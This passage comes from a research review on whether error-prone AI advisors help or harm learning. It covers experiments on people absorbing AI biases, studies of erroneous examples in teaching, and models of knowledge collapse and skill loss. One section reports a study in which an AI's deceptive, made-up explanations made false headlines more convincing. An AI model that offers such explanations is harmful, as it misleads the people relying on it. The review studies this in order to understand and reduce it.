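- **Advisor A** always explains that ragged edges mean a tumour, but in 30 cases it gives the opposite verdict from the one its own rule implies.
- **Advisor B** gives the right verdict in 95 cases, but always explains that bright growths are tumours. Brightness has nothing to do with it.

Some trainees copy the verdict and take no notice of the reason, while others ignore the verdict and apply the rule.

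| What the trainee does | With A | Later, without A | With B | Later, without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the verdict | 70% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Applies the rule | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Trainees who copy the advisor learn nothing, so they can only guess once it is gone. Those who apply A's rule are right every time, including in the 30 cases where A contradicts itself, while those who apply B's rule do no better than chance.

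A real group would contain both kinds of trainee. If a share *s* of them apply the rule and the rest copy, their average accuracy with the advisor is:

with A: 70 + 30*s*

with B: 95 − 45*s*

The two are equal when *s* is one third. If less than a third of trainees apply the rule, a hospital that tests them with the advisor switched on will prefer B. Later, A's trainees will average 50 + 50*s* and B's will average 50, so A teaches more as long as anyone applies its rule. Removing A's verdicts and keeping its explanations, as Gajos and Mamykina did with their Meal Assistant, would leave trainees with no verdicts to copy.

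The example shows that an advisor can, in principle, give poor recommendations and still teach well. But it assumes that A's explanations are always right. When a real system gets an answer wrong, its reasoning is often wrong too.

### Correct help from an unreliable source

One study seems at first to show that an advisor that is often wrong can still teach. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, had ChatGPT write worked solutions to 75 algebra and statistics problems. About 32% of the solutions failed a quality check, and every failed solution had both a wrong answer and wrong working. Yet people who practised with ChatGPT's solutions improved by 17 percentage points, compared with 12 points for those who had hints from human tutors and 2 points for those who had no hints.

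However, the learners never saw the faulty solutions. Bhandari checked every solution beforehand, which took about 38 seconds each, and dropped any problem whose solution was wrong. The study therefore shows that an unreliable source can supply good teaching material if somebody who knows the answers filters it. It did not test learners who also receive the faulty third.

Automatic filtering could also remove some of the errors. When the researchers generated ten solutions to each problem and kept the most common answer, the error rate fell to 2% or less in algebra and to 13% in statistics.

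There are reasons to be cautious about the gains. The 274 participants answered the same three questions before and immediately after practice. The ChatGPT group rose from 44% to 61% and the group without hints from 55% to 57%, so much of the difference in gains comes from the ChatGPT group's lower start. It started lower partly because more of its members had college algebra, the hardest subject.

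Some recent tutoring trials contain too few errors to help answer this question. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human experts supervised the sessions and reviewers found five factual errors in the AI tutor's 3,617 drafted messages.

The exercise advisor built by Buçinca and colleagues is a closer match to A. It was wrong on more than a quarter of the practice tasks, and the study kept its wrong recommendations, which misled people during practice. Yet participants who saw its recommendations contrasted with a predicted mistake later did better on their own than those who had practised without AI.

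Most of the direct evidence that an unfiltered, unreliable advisor can teach comes from this experiment, and that evidence is limited. The comparison with the no-AI group is less reliable than the study's other results, and the researchers didn't vary how often the AI was wrong. People may have learned from the good advice despite the bad, and might have learned more from an AI that made no mistakes.

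### When the errors reach the learner

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot to help people learn introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics. The 177 learners also had an online textbook and could search the web. They could report problems with a button under each answer, and the researchers offered a small bonus for doing so.

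Learners had only about a 15% chance of correctly reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from the university where Tiffany Li works. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

These scores come from practice with the chatbot available, so they measure aided accuracy. They would have dropped even if everyone had forgotten the false information by the next day. Undetected errors also harmed learning outcomes and people's confidence in their own ability, and this separate finding is the one relevant to teaching value. The size of the practice gap doesn't show how large that harm was. The study was also quasi-experimental, meaning that it lacked full random assignment, so the groups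 may have differed in other ways.

The way learners checked answers helps explain why they missed so many mistakes. Some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which rarely happens to a beginner. Others assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. The button and the bonus had given everyone a reason to expect mistakes, so a lack of warning is unlikely to be the only reason for the low rate of reports.

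### Random errors and systematic errors

An advisor's errors may do more harm if they form a pattern. Suppose advisor A's 30 wrong verdicts are split evenly between ragged and smooth growths. It then calls 35 of the 50 ragged growths tumours, and a trainee who saw only its verdicts could still work out the right rule. But if the 30 errors are on the 30 smallest growths, the verdicts fit a simple but partly false rule, in which ragged edges mean a tumour in large growths and a harmless growth in small ones.

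Glickman and Sharot (2024) compared the two kinds of error directly in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 120 people a cloud of moving dots and asked what percentage were moving to the right. After each estimate, people saw an algorithm's answer. Everyone worked with three algorithms for 30 trials each. One was always right, another was about 25 points too high on average, and the third made random errors with a standard deviation of 30 points.

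The second and third algorithms were equally far from the truth on a typical trial, but the third algorithm's errors were random, and random errors tend to cancel. Over 30 trials, their average will usually be within about 5.5 points (30/√30) of zero, while the second algorithm's average error stays near 25.

| Algorithm | People's average error (points) | People's average bias to the right (points) |
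|---|---|---|
| None, at the start | 15.0 | 0.6 |
| Always right | 13.5 | 1.3 |
| Random errors | 14.4 | 1.2 |
| Systematic error | 14.7 | 2.7 |

People gave each estimate before they saw the algorithm's answer, so these figures reflect what they had learned from earlier trials. They picked up only a small part of the systematic error. In a follow-up with 50 people who spent longer with the biased algorithm, their bias was larger, at 5.0 points. The algorithm with random errors created no detectable bias, but it didn't measurably improve people's estimates either. The experiment supports the claim that random errors do less damage, but it doesn't show that an advisor with random errors teaches well.

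People also reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence of the two was the same.

People can keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In Vicente and Matute (2023), *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images of fictitious tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. The researchers told them the rule, and people working without the AI got about 99% right. The simulated AI was wrong on every image with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones and right on all the others, which made it about 83% accurate overall. The table gives the share of these 40/60 images that people got wrong.

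| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second and third experiments, people who had used the AI kept making its mistake after it was switched off. In this unaided phase, they also extended the mistake to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never classified. In the second experiment, former AI users put 58% of these images in the category that matched the AI's bias, compared with 43% for people who had never had the AI. In the third, the figures were 74% for people who had already used the AI and 53% for people who had yet to use it.

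Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned a new rule from the AI, or may have needed time to start looking carefully again. The answers to the evenly balanced images favour the first explanation, because careful looking could not have settled those cases. But the unaided phase came immediately after the assisted one, so the experiments do not show whether the bias would have lasted until the next day. The AI was also an unusual advisor because it was much worse at the task than its users were.

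### Does it help to warn people?

Warnings reduce the harm but don't remove it. In the first experiment in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students did the same tissue task. One group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. While the AI was on, these groups misclassified 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively, of the images on which it was always wrong. After it was turned off, they misclassified 7%, 13% and 19%, but these later differences could be due to chance.

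A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes worked better in the second experiment, with 198 people. When they later classified images on their own, people who had read the warning got about 14% of the critical images wrong, compared with about 28% for those who had not. The warning had no detectable effect on how people classified the evenly balanced images, so it may have reduced copying without stopping people from generalising the AI's bias. In a third experiment, people who read the warning but never had the AI made fewer errors than people who had both.

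Knowing an advisor's error rate isn't enough to correct its errors. The students who got no figure guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. This was closer to the true 17% than either other group's guess, yet these students copied the AI the most. To reject its incorrect recommendations, they needed to know which images it got wrong.

An advisor that hedges every answer doesn't help learners tell which answers are wrong. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. They conclude that such a chatbot needs more credible signals of uncertainty, and that learners who stop using it need another way to stay engaged. A second design, with shorter answers, helped people notice logical errors but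 did not lead them to consult other sources more often.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

Advisor B also has a real counterpart. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. One group had no AI, a second had only the AI's advice, a third had the advice with correct explanations, and a fourth had it with incorrect explanations. The incorrect explanations accompanied correct advice, so a grader who looked only at the AI's answers would have found nothing wrong.

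People who got the incorrect explanations did worse when they later classified buildings alone, and they gave worse accounts of how to tell the styles apart. They also did worse while they still had the AI. That would not have happened if they had all simply copied its correct advice, so at least some must have tried to reason from the explanations. B's trainees do badly in the same way when they apply its rule. The experiment is good evidence that a highly accurate advisor can still teach something false.

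Explanations also make wrong answers more convincing. In the experiment mentioned earlier from *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing an AI's verdict. When the AI wrongly called a false headline true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and adding a made-up reason raised it by another 0.32. When the AI wrongly called a true headline false, belief fell by 1.72 points, and giving a reason lowered it by a further 0.72.

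People believed false headlines less when the AI's explanation did not logically support its verdict, so they were paying some attention to the reasoning. But they gave all these ratings right after seeing the verdict, so the experiment measures persuasion and can't show what they believed a week later.

Whether a learner can catch an error depends partly on its type. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined feedback that a language model wrote on statistics exams. Some mistakes were obvious, such as references to birds and fishes in feedback on a question about cats and dogs. The paper suggests that a student who confidently spots such an error might learn from the extra thought. The paper presents fluent but wrong explanations of statistical concepts, which students can't easily recognise, as a greater concern.

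Researchers can miss such errors too. In one illustration in their paper, Danry and colleagues treat "The black box in a plane is black" as true and label the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. The researchers had checked their material for truth before using it, though their results for headlines don't depend on this item.

### Mistakes as teaching material

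Teachers sometimes show students wrong answers on purpose. In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) gave 208 middle-school students problems about decimals. Some students solved the problems and got feedback. Others had to find, explain and correct a fictional student's errors, which were based on common misconceptions.

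The Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors* reports that the students who corrected errors did better on a delayed test, and that the benefit was not limited to strong or weak students. These students also judged their own performance more accurately but liked the lessons less.

The average benefit across such studies is small. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared wrong examples with correct ones or with ordinary problem-solving. Wrong examples had an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 55th percentile. They worked better when students received an explanation of the error or had to explain it themselves.

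Other results are less favourable. Vorobeva, Douglas and Muldner, in *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, found no benefit from adding wrong examples to an online fractions tutor for undergraduates. Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, found that worked examples raised mathematics performance by 0.48 standard deviations, but that the effects were larger in studies that used only correct examples than in studies that included incorrect ones.

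Barbieri and colleagues also found that asking students to explain the examples reduced the benefit, whereas Alemdag and colleagues found the opposite for wrong examples. A possible reason, which neither analysis tested, is that students can learn directly from a correct solution but learn little from a wrong one until they work out what went wrong.

Even the favourable studies give only limited evidence that an unreliable AI advisor can teach. In Adams and colleagues' study, students knew that the solutions were wrong and that they had to correct them. The researchers had chosen the errors because students often make them. A chatbot's user doesn't know which answers are wrong, and the errors may be unrelated to the user's own misunderstandings.

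An AI tutor could copy the classroom method by telling learners that some of its solutions contain mistakes, asking them to find the mistakes, and then revealing the answers. No published trial seems to have done this and later tested the learners alone. Li and colleagues came closest when they paid people to report errors, but their learners did not know where the errors were.

### What the learner needs in order to benefit

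A learner can use an unreliable advisor safely only by working out which answers to reject. Prior knowledge helps. In Li and colleagues' 2025 study, when the chatbot made errors, practice scores fell more among people who knew less about statistics, and more among women than men. People who had less experience with chatbots or whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. Li and colleagues therefore suggest keeping such chatbots out of a course until students have learned the basics.

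But knowledge protects people only if they use it. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, the people who first worked alone had an error rate of 7% on the 40/60 images. Once they had the AI's advice, the rate rose to 37%. About 81% of the participants in that experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes, and many of them followed it anyway. Feeling knowledgeable may not help either. Danry and colleagues found that people who rated themselves better informed about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

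Making people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice might get them to use what they know. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), data science students wrote hints about mistakes in other work. Those who wrote a hint first, then saw an AI's version and revised their own, produced significantly better hints than students without AI. Students who saw the AI's hint first did only marginally better than those without AI (p = 0.08), and the researchers found only about 34% of these students' hints to be free of negative influence from the AI's hint. These results concern the quality of work done with the AI, so they are not evidence of later skill.

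Glickman and Sharot's participants gave every estimate before seeing the algorithm's, and still absorbed its bias. The algorithm's answer was the only one they saw, so they had nothing to check it against. In the invented example at the start, the medical students argue with a diagnosis that is wrong two times in five, but they see a biopsy result after every case. Learners are much less likely to adopt an advisor's errors when they get the right answer from another source.

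## When should an advisor give up accuracy now so that its user learns?

An advisor may have to choose between giving a person information they can already use and information they would first have to learn to use. The second kind leads to more mistakes at first and fewer later. Several recent mathematical models show when the later gain outweighs the early mistakes and what this depends on, but they are not evidence of how people behave.

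### Choosing what a person sees

Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, imagine a doctor who predicts patients' risk of disease from test results. The doctor can run only a few tests on each patient, and an algorithm picks them. It makes no diagnosis. It knows how much each test matters, while the doctor has mistaken beliefs about this and corrects them by using the tests. The true outcome is:

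y = c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

Each x is a test result, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and c is a constant. The *a*'s are the true weights of the tests. The doctor gives each test a weight of their own, h, and treats any test they haven't seen as average. If the doctor knows c and the tests are unrelated to each other, the average squared error of the prediction is:

error = (sum of a² for unseen tests) + (sum of (a − h)² for seen tests)

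Showing a test therefore helps only if (a − h)² is less than a². A doctor who badly misreads a test predicts better without it. So it can be sensible to show a throat culture the doctor knows well instead of a more precise blood test they can't yet interpret.

The doctor learns by repetition. In Noti and colleagues' main illustration, each use of a test moves the doctor's weight closer to the true one:

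new h = w × old h + (1 − w) × a

If w is 0, the doctor learns the right weight after one use. If w is close to 1, learning is slow.

Suppose there are two tests and the doctor can run only one per patient. Test 1 has a true weight of 1, but the doctor starts with −0.5, so they read it backwards. Test 2 has a true weight of 0.4, and the doctor starts with 0.75. For the first patient, the error is 0.4² + 1.5² = 2.41 with test 1 and 1² + 0.35² = 1.12 with test 2. Running no test would give 1.16, so at this point test 1 is worse than nothing. If w is 0.5, the doctor's misjudgment of a test halves with each use:

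| Patient | Error if the doctor always gets test 1 | Error if the doctor always gets test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Total | 3.63 | 4.16 |

Test 2 has the lower total after three patients, and test 1 has the lower total from the fourth patient on.

The best choice depends on how much later patients count. Noti and colleagues give the algorithm a "patience" of δ, a number between 0 and 1. Each patient's error counts δ times as much as the previous patient's. We can also read δ as the chance that there will be another patient, which makes the expected number of patients 1/(1 − δ). Test 1 is the better choice once δ exceeds:

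δ* = (D − I) / (D − w²I)

I measures how much more informative test 1 is (1² − 0.4² = 0.84), and D measures how much more the doctor initially misjudges it (1.5² − 0.35² = 2.13).

| How fast the doctor learns | w | δ* | Expected patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0 | 0.61 | 2.5 |
| Misjudgment halves with each use | 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Misjudgment shrinks by 10% with each use | 0.9 | 0.89 | 9 |

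Noti and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. As the algorithm becomes more patient or the user learns faster, the best choice shifts towards more informative tests, and a patient enough algorithm always picks the most informative ones.

They also prove that the algorithm never needs to change its selection. Suppose it were better to show test 2 today and start on test 1 tomorrow than to start on test 1 now. Tomorrow, the doctor will know no more about test 1 and will be slightly better at using test 2, so waiting another day will again be at least as good. The same is true every day after that, so the algorithm can keep showing test 2 and never switch to test 1.

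The algorithm in this model is designed only to reduce the errors the doctor makes with its help. Even a designer who cares only about aided accuracy may therefore want the advisor to teach. The calculation leaves out how well the doctor would do if the algorithm were taken away, so it probably understates the value of teaching. On the other hand, it assumes that the doctor always learns from experience and never forgets. Noti and colleagues add that in an emergency it may be best to work with what the doctor already knows.

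### When test results are related

A fixed selection is best only if the tests are unrelated, which real tests rarely are. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) extends the model to related tests. In this version, the doctor estimates a missing result from the available ones, then weighs the estimate as if it were a real result.

One example is an AI that always recommends chest X-rays and blood cultures to a doctor who is learning to diagnose pneumonia. The doctor never sees an oxygen reading, so never learns how much oxygen matters. The doctor still takes the patient's probable oxygen level into account, but gives it the wrong weight.

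Some invented figures show how costly this can be. Score both tests so that a higher number means a sicker patient, and let their correlation be 0.8. The X-ray reveals everything the doctor needs (true weight 1), and oxygen adds nothing to it (true weight 0). The doctor weighs the X-ray correctly but gives oxygen a weight of 0.5, and would correct this after seeing one oxygen reading. With one test per patient, the AI has three obvious options:

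- **Always the X-ray:** The doctor infers the oxygen score from the X-ray and predicts 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 times the X-ray score, in effect counting some of the evidence twice. The error is 0.4² = 0.16 for every patient, forever.
- **Always oxygen:** The error is 0.61 for the first patient and 0.36 for each one after that, because oxygen is an imperfect substitute for the X-ray.
- **Oxygen once, then always the X-ray:** The error is 0.61 for the first patient and zero afterwards.

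After 100 patients, the total errors are 16, about 36 and 0.61. The first two keep growing while the third stays the same, so there is no limit to how many times worse a fixed selection can be. Guan and colleagues prove that such cases exist even when the correlation is weak. The best plan varies the tests at first, so the doctor learns about each one, and then settles on one set.

Their simulations show smaller losses in more ordinary cases. With two tests, the best fixed selection achieved 93% of the best plan's performance at a correlation of 0.5. At 0.99 it achieved 53%, which means almost twice the best plan's total error. In one simulated case, varying the tests was not worthwhile at correlations up to 0.5, but it was worthwhile for 49 rounds at 0.6 and for more than 150 at 0.99.

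The result depends on the assumption that the doctor learns about a test only by seeing it. A real doctor who kept finding that patients were less ill than predicted would probably start predicting milder illness, even without an oxygen reading. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that people might learn from inferred results and leave this to later work.

### When people can choose not to learn

The doctors in these two models learn just by using the tests they are given. But learning usually takes effort, and people may put in less when they have good advice, as the chess students with a help button did. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community of people who decide how much effort to put in.

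Each decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as the condition of a particular patient. The model then runs as follows:

1. A person who works on a case learns about that case. This private benefit is their only reason to make the effort.
2. The same effort adds a little to what everyone knows. A programmer who fixes a rare bug, for example, may post the solution online. Each contribution is so small that its author gains nothing from it, so people ignore this benefit when deciding how hard to work.
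3. An AI offers advice about the specific case. The more accurate the advice, the less a person gains by studying the case too.
4. People make less effort, so the community produces less general knowledge. Meanwhile, old knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and technologies appear.
5. Specific knowledge is worth less to people who lack general knowledge, so they make even less effort.

Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. Let ε be the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. When the stock of shared knowledge, K, is already low, the model's formulas imply that:

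- the effort people make is proportional to K^(ε/2)
- the effort needed to stop K from falling is proportional to K²

If shared knowledge halves, the effort needed to maintain it drops to a quarter. Actual effort drops only to a half if ε is 2, so knowledge recovers, but it drops to an eighth if ε is 6, so knowledge keeps shrinking. The dividing line is an ε of 4, at which people would cut their effort by about a third if its reward fell by 10%.

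Above that line, a community can end up with either a lot of shared knowledge or none, depending on how much it had to begin with. More accurate AI raises the starting amount needed to avoid collapse, and past a certain accuracy, every community collapses. Below the line, a community doesn't get stuck in collapse, but more accurate AI still reduces how much knowledge it keeps in the long run.

The threshold of 4 comes from the model's specific formulas. In an extension where contributions to shared knowledge fall more slowly than effort, for instance in proportion to its square root, the threshold rises to 8.

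### Why welfare can peak below full accuracy

A simplified version shows where the peak comes from. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Let S(a) be the chance that a person gets the specific part of a decision right, and G(a) the chance that they get the general part right once the community has had time to adjust to the AI. If a good decision needs both, and we ignore the cost of effort, welfare is:

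W(a) = S(a) × G(a)

A small improvement in the AI changes welfare at the rate:

W′(a) = S′(a) × G(a) − S(a) × |G′(a)|

The first term is the gain from better advice, which shrinks as people lose the general knowledge they need to use it. The second is the loss from weaker general knowledge. Welfare peaks where the two are equal. For example, take S = ½ + ½a and G = 1 − a²:

| AI accuracy | Specific part right | General part right | Both right |
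|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| ⅓ | 67% | 89% | 59% |
| ⅔ | 83% | 56% | 46% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In this example, the best accuracy is one third. In the invented formula for G, general knowledge disappears by assumption when the AI is perfect. Acemoglu and colleagues instead derive the decline in general knowledge from people's choices, and they also count the effort people save. Under a further technical condition, they find that long-run welfare falls once accuracy passes some level, whether ε is above or below 4.

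The result assumes that specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, that the same effort produces both, that people ignore how their effort benefits others, that general knowledge goes out of date, and that AI adds no general knowledge of its own. Acemoglu and colleagues relax the last assumption in two ways. If better AI also helps people pool what they know, and this effect isn't too strong, the best level of accuracy is still limited. If AI produces new knowledge at a fixed rate, shared knowledge never reaches zero, but it still declines as advice becomes more accurate.

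The paper concludes that a regulator could limit the accuracy of AI advice by adding random noise to it. If shared knowledge is already too low to recover under that limit, a temporary ban would come first. The paper also concludes that better ways of sharing knowledge, such as public forums and professional networks, always raise welfare in the model. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the research centre that issued the paper, adds that in professions with mandatory training, AI would erode shared knowledge but not eliminate it, because people there can't cut their learning so sharply.

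The case for a temporary ban is weaker than it looks. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so nothing that happens during a finite ban counts, including any worse diagnoses patients receive because of it.

### Objections to the collapse model

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critical appraisal of the model, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) agree that AI could lead people to contribute too little to shared knowledge. But they doubt that this must end in collapse, and point out that even the original paper predicts it only under certain conditions.

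Their most damaging objection is that AI already produces general knowledge. Any biologist can use the protein structures predicted by DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for a fixed contribution from AI, but Kallel and El Louadi let it grow as AI improves:

next year's knowledge = (1 − d) × this year's knowledge + human contributions + AI contributions

Here *d* is the share of knowledge that goes out of date each year. If an improvement in AI reduces human contributions by 3 units a year but adds 4 units of its own, shared knowledge grows. AI can also help people share what they learn, for instance by turning a programmer's fix into documentation. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can create new knowledge where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. They expect AI to create less where checking is slow or expensive. The objection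 is therefore weaker for knowledge such as how to handle a difficult client.

Kallel and El Louadi also argue that the model includes the knowledge people lose but leaves out new abilities, such as judging an AI's output. They admit that nobody knows whether these would make up for the loss. A third objection is that Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful, and later technologies caused similar fears that mostly proved wrong. But Kallel and El Louadi concede that AI differs from writing and printing because it can replace reasoning, so these earlier cases are limited evidence that fears about AI are also wrong.

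They also think a limit on accuracy is politically unrealistic. No company gains by making its own product worse, and a country that leads in AI has little reason to agree to a worldwide limit. This counts against the proposed remedy, but the problem could still be real. Both papers support better sharing of knowledge, which avoids this political difficulty.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Everyone in it lives for one period and works only for private benefit. Real communities include senior experts who teach and maintain standards for other reasons, such as reputation or concern for their students, and good AI advice doesn't remove those reasons. Even a few such experts would keep shared knowledge above zero. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whose help in raising children may have shaped the evolution of human longevity.

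Mathematically, these experts would have the same effect as AI that produces knowledge at a fixed rate. They would prevent total collapse, but shared knowledge would still decline as AI improved. The supply of experts also probably wouldn't stay fixed, since today's experts learned as beginners. Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) does model overlapping generations, with beginners learning experts' unwritten knowledge by working beside them. If firms automate the beginners' jobs, this knowledge may not reach the next generation. Adding generations to a model therefore doesn't necessarily make its predictions more hopeful.

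### What data would test the model

Kallel and El Louadi's remaining objection is that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort to learn responds to the quality of AI answers, even though the threat of collapse depends on it. The response probably varies between fields. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect, which may keep them learning even when AI gives good answers.

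Existing evidence shows only parts of the process. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study which found that activity on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT came out. Programmers may have been producing less shared knowledge, or they may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company websites.

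Kallel and El Louadi propose studying organisations that introduce AI assistants to different teams at different times. Researchers would compare each team's public contributions, including documentation, shared code and published explanations, before and after the introduction. They would also need to track private channels and distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop contributing. A few years of data might still miss slower changes in professional norms.

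Such a study would not measure ε directly, because Kallel and El Louadi define responsiveness as the change in effort when AI becomes more accurate, while the threshold of 4 concerns the change in effort when the reward for effort falls. Suppose a new assistant reduces effort by 30%. If it also reduced the reward by 10%, ε is about 3.4, below the threshold, but if it reduced the reward by only 5%, ε is about 7, well above it. Researchers therefore need to know how much the reward changed. They could control this by randomly varying how much they pay people for solving cases well without AI.

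Evidence that people use the time they save to produce more shared knowledge, or that AI adds as much as it displaces, would count against the model more directly. Kallel and El Louadi also suggest checking whether AI advice gets worse in fields that rely heavily on it. That would test their own account of the process better than it would test the original equations, which hold the AI's accuracy fixed. In those equations, the advice loses value because people can no longer use it.

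### When better advice stops people from looking

Good advice can also lead to worse decisions immediately, without any change in skill or shared knowledge. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a person who receives AI advice and then decides how much more information to gather before acting. The person weighs the time and attention this takes against the expected benefit, but Chen and colleagues judge only the quality of the final decision.

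In their example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Not treating always scores 0.

| Patient's condition | Chance | Score for treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, mild benefit from treatment | 30% | +1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe, large benefit from treatment | 10% | +3 |

Without AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to investigate before deciding. The average score is 0.364, and subtracting the equivalent of 0.244 for the investigation leaves a net benefit of 0.120.

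Now an AI flags every severe case and no others. The doctor treats the flagged patients, which contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to the average score. Of the remaining patients, one in three would benefit slightly from treatment and two in three would be harmed. Finding those who would benefit is no longer worth the effort, so the doctor stops investigating and treats none of them. The average score falls to 0.300, about 18% lower than without AI, while the doctor's net benefit rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

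Before the doctor had the AI, one investigation could reveal both severe cases and milder ones that would benefit from treatment. The AI takes over the more valuable part of that search, and the rest isn't worth the doctor's time on its own. The doctor saves effort, but some patients miss a treatment that would have helped them. This isn't overreliance, because the AI is never wrong and the doctor uses its advice rationally.

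Chen and colleagues prove that, under a broad class of information costs, this can happen only when there are three or more possible conditions. In another of their examples, advice leads a person to pay more attention to a routine category and less to three important ones, although decision quality falls by less than 1%. Making advice easier to understand can also lower decision quality, because people then have more reason to use it instead of investigating for themselves.

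More accurate advice can thus make decisions worse at first, but perfect advice makes them as good as possible. In the treatment example, an AI that revealed every patient's exact condition would raise the score to 0.6. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, by contrast, near-perfect advice is the most harmful kind in the long run. A regulator who limited accuracy because of that model could make decisions worse in a case like Chen and colleagues'. Requiring follow-up tests, or rewarding doctors for doing them, might work better. Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations using AI record how much people investigate as well as what they decide.

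#### How this differs from losing a skill

The doctor in the treatment example can investigate as well as ever. If the AI were removed, the doctor would start investigating again and the score would return to 0.364. The effect therefore can't explain why the Polish endoscopists found fewer adenomas on days when their AI was off.

Models of skill loss need a variable that carries over from one decision to the next. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person whose skill grows with practice and decays when they hand work to an AI. The person hands over more whenever the AI seems to do better than they do. Two people who start with slightly different skills can then end up with one still capable and the other dependent. A more capable AI can make more people dependent, because handing over work looks like a good idea for longer. If the person instead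 hands over a fixed share of work, their skill settles at the same level wherever it starts.

Some of these conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models AI help and human effort as perfect substitutes, so more help always lowers long-run skill. The effect on productivity is less obvious, and depends on whether the loss of skill outweighs the AI's direct contribution.

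The two effects could also be connected. A doctor who stops investigating because the advice is good gets less practice, and after a few years might no longer be able to investigate well. Chen and colleagues' model covers the drop in investigation, and Huang and Vishnoi's covers the loss of skill, but neither covers both.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) considers a firm that can keep a worker involved in a task that an AI usually handles. Keeping the worker involved reduces output now but builds skill for the times when the AI fails. In the model, if the AI works with probability π, the opportunity to learn is proportional to π(1 − π). The reasoning is that people need both good output to learn from and failures to practise on. The product is 0.25 when the AI works half the time, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. Under this formula, when the AI's reliability rises from 90% to 99%,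 the worker has to step in a tenth as often but has about a ninth of the opportunity to learn how. The formula is a simplification, and the paper also tests alternatives.

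## Can tests of the model alone show whether it teaches?

Measuring teaching value takes a trial with people, and a developer may release a new model before the trial ends. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) points out that studies with learners are also expensive and must meet strict ethics and privacy rules. Developers therefore want a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, that they can run quickly on any model. They also need automatic scores for training, because a tutor that learns by trial and error has to practise on thousands of conversations.

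A test without learners can show what a model does, such as whether it finds a student's mistake, states something false or gives away the answer. The test's scores can at best predict teaching value, not measure it, and someone has to check that prediction against real learners.

### Solving problems and teaching them

MathTutorBench has seven tasks. Two test mathematical knowledge by asking the model to solve word problems and to break solutions into guiding questions. Three test whether the model can judge a student's solution, find the first mistake, and reach the right answer after the student has proposed a wrong one. In the last two, the model writes the teacher's next reply in a conversation, once with a short prompt and once with detailed instructions on how to teach.

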